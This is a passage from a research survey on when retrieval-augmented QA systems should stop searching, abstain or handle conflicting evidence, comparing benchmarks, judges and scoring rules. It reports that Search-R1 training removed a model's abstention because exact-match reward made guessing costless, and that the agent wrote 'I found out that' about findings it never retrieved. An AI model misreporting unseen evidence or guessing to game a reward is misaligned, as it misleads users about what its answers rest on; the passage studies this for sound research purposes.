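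For each question *q*, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *n* the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A system that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once costs 1,200 per question. If 60% of its responses are correct, its TPC is 2,000. A second search that adds 1,000 tokens to what the model reads costs another 750. If it doesn't make any more responses correct, TPC rises to 3,250.

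Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of search turns for o4-mini (2025) from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving at around seven turns. On unanswerable questions, the model abstained less often as the limit increased, and TPC rose throughout. Across nine models, allowing searches raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Average TPC doubled, from 382 to 765.

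A rising TPC doesn't prove that the extra searches were wasted. It also rises when they produce new correct answers but use more tokens for each one than the previous average, and a user may well find those answers worth the extra tokens.

### Answers that come too soon

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured the opposite error, answering too early, with a benchmark called SeekBench. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) judged every search result against the query that produced it. A result was sufficient if it seemed to contain the answer, and clear if it was straightforward and concerned one subject rather than, say, two films with the same title. A run answered too early if it gave a final answer without ever having retrieved a result that was both sufficient and clear.

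The study covered 28,493 runs on seven benchmarks, four of them multi-hop. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) answered too early in 63.1% of runs. Agents trained with reinforcement learning did so in 35.3%. Search-R1 had the lowest rate, 22.6%, but it was also the most likely to fail to answer when it had good evidence (18.7%).

An appendix on the timing of answers reports that the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of runs. Later work, including *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), has repeated this figure. Shao and colleagues don't reconcile it with the 35.3%. The lower figure is safer to cite because it has an explicit definition.

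Even that definition doesn't establish whether a run could answer the original question. Passage A is good evidence for the query "Who was chief engineer of the Larkfield Bridge?", so a run that stopped there and guessed a university would not count as answering too early. The measured rate of early answers is therefore probably too low for multi-hop questions. The requirement for clarity can push it too high, because a model can sometimes answer correctly from a result that mentions two people.

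Newer models also stop searching early, at least on other tasks. Liu and colleagues had seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026), update the documentation of software projects. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent stopped before it found the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Such runs can still be long, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing.

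Agents can also stop searching too early when many results repeat the same claim. In *EchoSpec* (2026), these repeats, or "echoes", filled the top results, and agents stopped before reaching the primary evidence. Depending on the agent, 53% to 72% of runs reached that evidence when there was one echo, but only 20% to 31% did when there were eight.

### How a better judge lowered accuracy

One remedy is to train a separate judge to decide when Search-R1 should stop searching. Luo first trained a judge to answer yes or no. Training raised its average precision from 0.732 to 0.828 on a diagnostic set of 200 questions. Average precision measures how well a judge ranks the points where stopping is right above those where stopping is wrong.

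Yet exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43. The judge had become better at ranking stopping points, but it still scored too many bad ones above the threshold, and each run ended at the first point that crossed it. Setting the threshold above zero might have avoided some of the drop in exact match.

Luo then trained a judge that also had to list the missing information. Wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24, exact match recovered to 35.5%, and the average number of searches rose to 2.39. An untrained model that wrote the same kind of list scored 1.5 points lower in exact match, a difference that could be due to chance.

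For the main test, Luo trained a judge of this second kind on 900 questions, using Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from 2026. He used 100 other questions to choose its threshold and 800 new ones to test it. The judge cut the number of searches by 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. Luo had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points. The saving doesn't account for the computation needed to run the judge, which may cancel it.

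The judge ended 69 runs early, and 27 of these stops (39%) were unsafe. On the 100 questions used to set the threshold, 10 of its 11 decisions to stop had been right, but 11 decisions are far too few to set a threshold reliably. The judge was also too cautious. On 294 questions it could have stopped safely before Search-R1 did, but it did so on only 42.

The 27 unsafe stops lowered overall accuracy only slightly. They changed six answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. In the other cases, Search-R1 would have been wrong anyway, or the final answer was right even though the stop did not meet Luo's definition of safe. Average accuracy over 800 questions can therefore look fine even when more than a third of the early stops are unsafe.

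A stop is "safe" only in the sense that the probe's answer at that point matched the benchmark's. Luo states explicitly that this doesn't mean the evidence was complete. A stop counts as safe if the probe guesses correctly without complete evidence, and it can count as unsafe if the run has both gold passages but the probe misinterprets them.

### Judges that list what is missing

Luo took the idea of listing gaps from *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026). A judge that outputs only "Yes" or "No" can output "Yes" without checking every hop. The S2G-RAG judge must classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient and, if it is insufficient, describe each gap in four fields: the type of gap, the person or thing concerned, the missing attribute or relation, and a short explanation. It must use only the retrieved evidence, not what it learned in training.

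For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", the first search may show that the director is Chris Columbus. The judge would then output "Chris Columbus" as the person and "country of birth" as the missing attribute. The system adds these words to the original question to make the next query. The judge can still wrongly label the evidence sufficient, but when it correctly labels the evidence insufficient, its output now also leads to a useful search.

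S2G-RAG reached an F1 of 53.5 on HotpotQA and 45.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA with Llama-3-8B (2024) writing the answers. ReSP scored 47.2 and 38.3, but Li and colleagues copied those scores from the ReSP paper, so the set-ups differ somewhat. With a keyword retriever, S2G-RAG scored 56.5 on HotpotQA. Removing the judge lowered this to 37.6 but also removed the gap-based queries, so the drop doesn't show how much the improved stopping decisions contributed.

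In a test on HotpotQA, the judge more often continued the search unnecessarily than stopped it too early. It labelled sufficient evidence as insufficient in 31.60% of all cases, and insufficient evidence as sufficient in 6.44%. The evidence was therefore insufficient in at most 68.40% of cases, and the judge wrongly accepted it in at least 9.4% of those (6.44 / 68.40).

In these figures, evidence counts as sufficient if the system retrieved pages with all the gold titles. But the judge receives only sentences selected from those pages. If the selection left out the sentence with the answer, a verdict of "insufficient" was correct but counted as an error. Some of the 31.60% may therefore be correct decisions.

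### Checklists

A checklist is stricter, because the system can stop only when every item has evidence. The register of open sub-questions that Wei and colleagues added to A-RAG works this way. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a list written before the search begins. Each item describes the evidence needed for one hop, and a small trained model checks every retrieved sentence against it. The system stops when all the items have a match.

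The same search loop can stop too late with one model and too early with another. The HALT experiments used an agent that writes its own follow-up questions and searches for up to eight rounds in a small pool of paragraphs that always includes the gold ones. With Qwen2.5-3B (2024), the agent searched until it reached its limit on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, it almost always stopped by itself, but the checklist was still incomplete when it stopped on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions.

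Roh and Han then made the 7B agent continue searching on those questions. On the HotpotQA ones, exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Most of this gain came from the extra searching, since continuing to the eight-round limit regardless of the checklist gave 31.1%. The checklist was mainly useful for identifying which runs to continue. Across all questions, exact match rose by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue.

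They also tried a plain yes-or-no judge on the 3B agent's runs, stopping a run when the model gave "Yes" a probability above 95%. On HotpotQA, it stopped 43% of the runs, some of them too early, and F1 was a modest 1.9 points lower than with the checklist. The judge was an untrained 3B model from 2024, and a current model might do much better.

How well the checklist works depends on its items. HALT saved 45% of the 3B agent's search rounds on HotpotQA when the items came from the benchmark's own labels, but 18% when a model wrote them from the question alone. With model-written items, it saved only 2% on MuSiQue. A list written before the first search can't include a linking entity that the system has yet to find. It also wouldn't protect against the missing date in the Larkfield case, because its items would be that someone was chief engineer of the bridge and that this person studied somewhere,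 and passages A and B satisfy both.

### A separate exit for unanswerable questions

None of these rules helps if the collection doesn't contain the answer. ReSP answers after its third "No", and S2G-RAG answers when it runs out of rounds. Both therefore use the same answering step whether they have enough evidence or have run out of searches.

The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) answers as soon as it has sufficient evidence. If gaps remain at the round limit, the model makes a final check and can declare the question unanswerable. It does so when important parts of the question still have no support, recent searches have returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the same lines of search keep failing. The system keeps a record of irrelevant documents so that the model can make this judgement.

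With GPT-4.1-mini (2025), the system reached an F1 of 64.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 47.9 for IRCoT. But the experiments didn't test the second exit separately. A benchmark whose questions all have answers also can't show whether a system gives up at the right time.

A system could also use HALT's checklist to decide whether to answer, abstaining whenever an item remains open. When Roh and Han had the 3B agent search all of Wikipedia, the checklist was complete on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Exact match on those was 39.1%, compared with 10.9% overall. The agent was therefore more likely to be right when the checklist was complete, but a system that followed this rule would abstain on nearly every question and still get most of its answers wrong.

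Telling a model that it may abstain helps somewhat. When Xie and colleagues gave six models this instruction, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with about the same loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

Training can remove a model's ability to abstain when evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* reports that Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After at most 100 steps of Search-R1 training, it abstained on only 3% to 14%, depending on the run. The reward was exact match, which gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so guessing could raise the model's reward but never lower it.

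A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *λ* points. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With *λ* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with *λ* = 3, only if it is at least 75% sure. Search-R1's reward corresponds to *λ* = 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than saying that the evidence is missing.

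## Answering without enough evidence

Suppose the search for the Larkfield answer has ended with passage A but not passage B. The retrieved text shows that Mara Voss was chief engineer until 1961, but not where she studied. The system now has four options:

- It can abstain and report that it found no source for her university.
- It can give a marked partial answer, naming Voss and adding that her university is still missing.
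- It can answer "Delft" because the model remembers this from training.
- It can guess a likely university.

A remembered answer or a guess can look exactly like an answer taken from passage B. Even a correct answer is unsupported unless the retrieved text establishes it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when given a document that mentions only *Hamlet*. The reader can't check that answer against the document, and answering from memory produces errors whenever the model's memory is wrong.

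Exact match gives an answer marked as partial a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. By contrast, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts a response as proper abstention if a tool fails and the agent clearly labels the parts of its output that it couldn't verify.

### What sufficient context means

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave the standard definition of having enough text to answer. For a question *Q* and retrieved text *C*,

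$$\text{Sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" means that *A'* is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is true. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a working system can use it too.

The text must also supply every link in the reasoning. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to answer where Bob was born. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes the text sufficient.

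To test ways of labelling cases at scale, Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the text was enough to answer the question in 115 question-text pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched 93% of these labels when its prompt included one worked example. Checking only whether the text contained the correct answer matched 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to rate texts from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA (a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time).

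Gemini rated 55.4% of the MuSiQue texts insufficient, even though the benchmark supplies the gold paragraphs along with the distractors. Some gold paragraphs may lack the needed fact, as Mo and colleagues suspected, but Gemini may also have been too strict. The 115 test pairs came from four other datasets, so the 93% may not apply to MuSiQue. GPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2024 also correctly answered 40% to 61% of the MuSiQue cases that Gemini had rated insufficient, compared with only 10% to 23% of the cases that people had labelled insufficient. The human-labelled questions were chosen to depend on the text, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

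### When some text is worse than none

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports a widely cited result for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024. The model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. Later work sometimes repeats these numbers without naming the model, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) does.

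The two percentages appear to cover different questions. The 10.2% is a share of all questions, while the 66.1% is a share of those whose text Gemini rated insufficient, which may be harder. A fairer comparison would use the same questions both times. If a share *f* of the questions had insufficient text, Gemma's error rate on them with no text could have been at most

$$\frac{10.2\%}{f}$$

That is about 18% for MuSiQue and HotpotQA, where *f* is roughly 0.55, and 45% for FreshQA, where *f* is 0.23. Insufficient text therefore raised Gemma's error rate by at least 21 points, whichever benchmark the figure comes from.

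Other models from 2024 also abstained less once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. But Mistral 7B gave slightly fewer wrong answers on MuSiQue with retrieved text (59.4%) than without it (63.6%). Mistral's figures include questions where the text was sufficient, so wrong answers could still have risen where it wasn't. Gemma does show the effect, but it can't be assumed to hold for every language model, and the rates are now out of date.

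### Telling a model to abstain

Models can answer without enough evidence even when they are told not to. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and gave them 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M) of the questions without sufficient evidence. The largest, Qwen3-32B, answered 48.7%. The models also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence. None of the models was newer than 2025, and their answers were limited to 24 tokens, which left no room to reason first.

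A month earlier, Setiawan (2026) found almost the reverse in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. He tested Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and the mostly single-hop Natural Questions. When he removed every gold passage and told the models to abstain if the text was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions.

The difference may lie in how much evidence was left. Setiawan's models saw passages on similar topics, none of which contained the answer. Chen and colleagues often removed just one needed passage and left the others in place, or paired a passage with a closely related question that it didn't answer. Setiawan also made the models fill in a separate field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have made them abstain more often. The models differed too, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered. But a failed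 multi-hop search usually leaves some hops answered, and in that respect it is more like the cases where models kept answering.

Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a wrong one. One altered passage, about the singer Tami Lynn, gave the name Anne Archer. Under the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted name. The instruction was to check whether the text contained enough information, not whether the information was true. By Joren and colleagues' definition, such a passage can be sufficient because it offers a plausible answer.

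The rate was about 63% on Natural Questions but only 20% on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain of facts in a multi-hop question, and that the models detect the break. A simpler explanation is that his misleading condition included only one of HotpotQA's two gold passages, so the evidence was incomplete as well as false, which could also have led the models to abstain.

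He also tried comparing each answer with the one the model gave from memory, and abstaining when they differed. This cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but the system then abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages. A retrieved passage is most useful when it corrects or adds to what the model remembers, and this check treats that as a warning sign. (Comparing retrieved passages with one another is a separate problem.)

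### Questions that the evidence partly covers

A single verdict of "answer" or "abstain" works poorly when the evidence covers only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, using 30 cases built from three-part questions in November 2026. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English score is needed, and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covers only some parts, and a judge model scores each part separately.

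Given the material and no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. With this instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

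The remaining errors were overstatements. For example, a model turned the material's "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The measured rate of these errors depended on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged them in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same responses, flagged them in 17% and 19%.

The scoring counted silence as withholding, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean the model told the reader what was missing. The parts were also independent, which makes a partial answer easy to give. In a multi-hop chain, the missing fact is often the one the user asked for, so a partial answer can offer only the earlier hops. "Voss was chief engineer until 1961, but I found nothing about her education" is still useful because it gives the reader a name to look up.

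### Answers from memory presented as retrieved

Newer and stronger models know more, so they have more opportunity to answer without evidence. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran tested search agents on 300 HotpotQA questions with linking entities. They removed the gold articles from a collection of 21 million passages, along with any other passage that contained the answer. The agents could search as usual, but they could only answer correctly from memory or by luck.

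An ordinary search tool always returns its closest matches, so a failed search looks just like a successful one. The researchers therefore also tried a tool that returned a message saying it had found no reliable results and the collection might lack the information. In another condition, the tool worked as usual, but the agent's general instructions were to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence.

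| Agent | Wrong, ordinary tool | Right from memory, ordinary tool | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, tool reports failure | Abstained, general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 84.3% | 3.3% | 12.3% | 97.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 55.0% | 3.3% | 41.3% | 100.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 48.7% | 9.3% | 40.7% | 80.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 47.7% | 28.3% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
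| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 49.7% | 41.3% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Search-R1 (2025) | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | not tested |

(Some runs gave no answer, so the first three columns don't always add up to 100%.) The Qwen models and Haiku mostly abstained when the tool reported a failure. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed their behaviour and kept answering from memory. They abstained more often when given the general instruction, but Opus still did so on only a fifth of the questions.

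Opus was right from memory on 41.3% of the questions, so a user who only wants the most likely answer may prefer it to a model that abstains. But it was wrong even more often. The "wrong" column is an upper limit, because it includes hedged answers and the scoring relied on string matching. The counts also omit a distinction that matters a great deal to the reader, which is whether Claude presented an answer as a search finding or labelled it as its own recollection.

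Search-R1 is a clearer case. After the tool reported failure, the agent searched more and answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agent's reasoning described a finding it had never seen. In one run, the agent wrote "I found out that" after four failed searches in a row. Its exact-match reward gave no credit for abstaining. *EchoSpec* found that the released Search-R1-7B abstained 5 to 15 points less often than its base model on seven question-answering benchmarks.

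### Sufficient for whom?

Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency is a property of the question and the passages alone. Two models that read the same passages may differ in whether they answer correctly, but not in whether the passages contain the answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, take the opposite view. They measure sufficiency by how likely a particular model is to answer correctly:

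$$p^*(x) = \Pr(\text{the model's answer is correct} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question together with the available evidence. The same evidence can then be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another.

Suppose the system has only passage A, but the model learned in training that Voss studied at Delft. Chen and colleagues would call the evidence insufficient and "Delft" an unsupported answer that happens to be right, so the system should search again, abstain or mark the answer as unverified. Li and colleagues would call the evidence sufficient for this model, because it will probably answer correctly, so the system can answer.

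Li and colleagues' main argument is that a system deciding whether to answer needs an estimate of its chance of being right, which a yes-or-no label can't express. They tested three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, all from 2026, on three-hop MuSiQue questions with different combinations of the three gold paragraphs. On the chain questions they analysed most closely, an untrained model given the paragraphs for the first two hops had a confidence of 0.71 but answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Its confidence apparently reflected having two-thirds of the evidence. After the model was trained on success rates for different combinations of evidence, this confidence fell to 0.16.

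The same experiment shows a weakness in their definition. The models' success rate was high whenever they had the last paragraph and one of the other two, even though this left out a link in the chain. The models may have remembered that link, or picked the only suitable answer in three short paragraphs. In the Larkfield case, a model with passage B but not passage A could answer "Delft" because no other university is mentioned. Li and colleagues' measure would count passage B as sufficient, even though nothing in it connects Voss with the bridge.

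Chen and colleagues object that training on right and wrong answers teaches a model to recognise what it knows rather than what the passages contain. They tested this with questions about invented news events, which no model can remember. Four methods that judge evidence through a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at telling sufficient from insufficient passages, where 0.5 is chance. But these methods relied on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may reflect the model's size more than the approach. *MemoReason* (2026) found weak evidence that models answer without support more often when a document concerns real facts rather than invented ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

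Both definitions are useful, because *p*\* estimates whether an answer will be right, while text-only sufficiency determines whether a reader could check it. If a system is meant to answer from its sources, it needs a passage that supports the answer, however high *p*\* is. If the user mainly wants a correct answer, refusing to use the model's memory loses answers it would have got right. The system could instead give those answers and clearly label them as coming from memory, so that the reader can judge them.

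Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. On HotpotQA, at the most cautious settings, this improved Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% over using confidence alone. On MuSiQue, adding the sufficiency label made no difference. Because the method predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the text supports it, it can still let through a correct but unsupported answer.

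### Detecting a gap before writing the answer

If sufficiency depends only on the question and passages, a separate program can check it before the main model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built such a detector, RINSE, which adds up three scores with equal weight:

1. It cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for a match to each piece in the passages.
2. A small reading model looks for a stretch of text that seems more likely to be an answer than "no answer" does.
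3. Qwen2.5-1.5B reads the question with the five most relevant passages, and RINSE measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state in sufficient cases.

With only passage A, the Larkfield question should score badly on the first check, since nothing in the passage matches "university" or "study".

RINSE was tested on pairs of versions of the same case, one with enough evidence and one without. It scored the version with enough evidence higher 83.7% of the time across six datasets. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' prompt. The comparison somewhat favours RINSE because GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no. It gave both versions the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a correct answer.

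Artificial test cases can also be too easy. On HotpotQA, the researchers replaced a needed passage with one that usually shared fewer words with the question. A simple measure of word overlap identified the version with enough evidence 94.1% of the time, more often than RINSE (85.3%). On pairs that tied on this measure, RINSE scored 77.6%. Its 81.3% on passages from real search engines is therefore better evidence that it works.

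Using RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 models had a modest effect. The models answered 51.1% of cases with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer cases with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. The gate's value depends partly on how often evidence is missing. If it is missing for 20 questions in 100, the gate prevents about 2.5 unsupported answers and blocks about 6 supported ones.

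Chandradevan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they replaced their perfect failure reports with automatic ones. A low-compute detector based on search scores reported failure on only 37% of the HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B could not answer from the collection. A language model that judged each passage reported failure on 71% of them, but also on 36% of the answerable questions.

### The price of caution

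A system can avoid every unsupported answer by never answering, so a count of errors is meaningless without a count of the right answers lost. The penalty *λ* for a wrong answer, introduced above for training, can also serve for scoring:

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - \lambda \times \text{wrong}$$

An abstention scores 0. The table applies this to three invented systems, each with 100 questions.

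| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with *λ* = 1 | Score with *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Very cautious | 30 | 1 | 69 | 30 | 29 | 27 |

Each system scores higher under one of the three rules. With no penalty for wrong answers, the cautious system misses 10 points for the right answers it withheld and gains nothing for avoiding 30 wrong ones. Exact match has no such penalty, so a developer who picks the system with the highest exact match will tend to pick one that guesses.

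*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-3B (2024) on multi-hop questions. The version trained only on answerable cases had the highest exact match and F1, but it never abstained, however little evidence it had. Another version was trained on each question with four levels of evidence, from nothing useful to more than enough, and learned to abstain at the first two. It abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient cases and had a reasonable F1 of 58.4, but it failed to answer about one in six cases where the evidence had just become sufficient.

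Half of those training cases called for abstention. Joren and colleagues had tried a smaller share, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of 2,000 training examples for Mistral 7B. The model then abstained on 1% to 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before training. The other 1,600 examples seem to have had a stronger effect than the 400 changed ones.

In Setiawan's results with good passages, a simple instruction to abstain turned 378 answers into abstentions, of which about 205 had been wrong and 173 right. Under exact match, the instruction therefore lowers the score by 173 points. If each wrong answer is penalised by *λ* points, the instruction gains 205*λ* and loses 173, so it improves the score once *λ* exceeds about 0.84, which is nearly as much as a right answer earns.

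When the penalty for wrong answers is higher, current confidence estimates are not reliable enough on hard questions. Li and colleagues had a Qwen model answer only the 10% of MuSiQue cases on which their trained estimate was most confident. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% using the untrained estimate. Both figures are below the 75% needed when *λ* = 3, so the model would have scored better by abstaining on everything.

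## When retrieved passages disagree

Suppose the Larkfield search gives the answering model all four passages, which together include both chief engineers, their dates and their universities. In some systems, an earlier step would already have dropped one side of the disagreement.

An evidence conflict occurs when retrieved passages support incompatible answers to the same question or sub-question. Passages A and C appear to conflict because A names Mara Voss as chief engineer and C names Tom Ilves, but both can be true because the dates differ. If two biographies of Voss gave different universities for the same degree, at least one would have to be wrong, so a model that treats both cases the same way will mishandle one of them.

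### How often searches return different answers

The most widely cited figure comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched Google for 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, and a crowd worker looked for different answers in up to ten results for each question. About 25% of the questions had at least two answers, and 10% had at least three.

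The study counted any two different answers as a conflict, even if they did not strictly contradict each other. A single worker judged each question and saw only short snippets. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and agreed only moderately with the workers on whether there was a conflict (Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Real contradictions were therefore probably rarer than 25%, although later work sometimes cites the figure as a rate of "contradictory evidence".

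Multi-hop questions give conflicts more chances to occur. If each hop had an independent 25% chance of returning different answers, about 44% of two-hop questions would have at least one conflict (1 − 0.75²). This applies to searches of the open web. A collection of Wikipedia pages should produce fewer conflicts, because it often states each fact only once or twice.

Models did worse on the questions with conflicts. GPT-4o-mini (2024) matched the reference answer exactly on 42.5% of them and 54.1% of the others, though those with conflicts may also have been harder in other ways. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions designed to produce bad search results. OpenAI's o3 (2025) did better when the results were expected to mix right and wrong answers (34.7% correct) than when they were expected to contain no right answer (30.0%). On the hardest 111 questions, GPT-5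 (2025) reached 43.2% with search.

### Kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements by whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. If so, the passages offer "complementary information". If not, the conflict may come from outdated information, misinformation, or differing opinions or research results. Each type calls for a different response, as these variations on the Larkfield case show.

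| Why the passages disagree | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Different things share a name | Two towns each have a Larkfield Bridge | Give both answers and say which bridge each concerns |
| One passage is outdated | A 1960 page calls Voss the current chief engineer, and a 1963 page names Ilves | Give the current answer, perhaps mentioning the old one |
| Opinions differ | Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the design | Describe both views without taking a side |
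| One passage is false | A careless page names Ghent as Voss's university | Leave out the false claim and answer from reliable sources |
| Good sources contradict each other | Two careful biographies name different universities | Report both and say that the evidence doesn't settle it |

Cattan and colleagues have no separate category for the last row. They put unsettled historical questions, such as where the hot dog came from, under differing opinions because the response to both is much the same.

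The type of disagreement depends on the question as well as the passages. For "Who was chief engineer of the Larkfield Bridge?", passages A and C are complementary, and a good answer names both people with their dates. For "Who was chief engineer when it opened?", only Ilves is correct. In a multi-hop question, the model also has to keep Voss paired with Delft and Ilves with Leeds.

Short extracts can make complementary facts look contradictory. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. Some of the conflicts behind the 25% figure might also have disappeared if the workers had read whole pages.

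### Telling a model which kind of conflict it has

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, from 458 queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled every query, settled their differences, and passed the result to a third for review. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, differing opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. The researchers had picked queries likely to cause conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

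An LLM judge marked whether each response suited the type of conflict. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) with its reasoning mode on.

| Type | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Differing opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
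| All queries | 68.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

Predicting the type of conflict raised the overall score by about eight points, and all of the gain came from questions of opinion. With a plain prompt, the model often gave one view or clearly favoured it. When it had to name the type of conflict, it was twice as likely to describe the debate. The extra step made results slightly worse on queries with no conflict, perhaps because the model sometimes identified a dispute where there was none. The best model at predicting types, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right only 65.3% of the time.

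These scores measure how a response treats the disagreement, not whether its facts are right. On queries with a single correct answer, the six model set-ups included that answer in 87% to 92% of responses, and giving them the correct type changed this by less than a point. Later work has wrongly described the 24-point average gain from the correct type as a gain in accuracy.

More recent models still have trouble acting on a conflict they have noticed. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on contradictions in stored facts about a user. The models were better at identifying the conflict than at expressing the right amount of doubt or asking the user a question that would resolve it. Conflicts between web pages may be different, since a user often can't settle them.

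Training can help models with the related decision of whether to answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 to judge every document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. On 736 test examples, no untrained model scored above 0.429 for refusing at the right times (F1, from 0 to 1), while every trained model scored at least 0.826. This doesn't show that the models became better at resolving conflicts between documents that contain an answer, which is a different skill from refusing when the documents lack one.

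### Several problems in one set of documents

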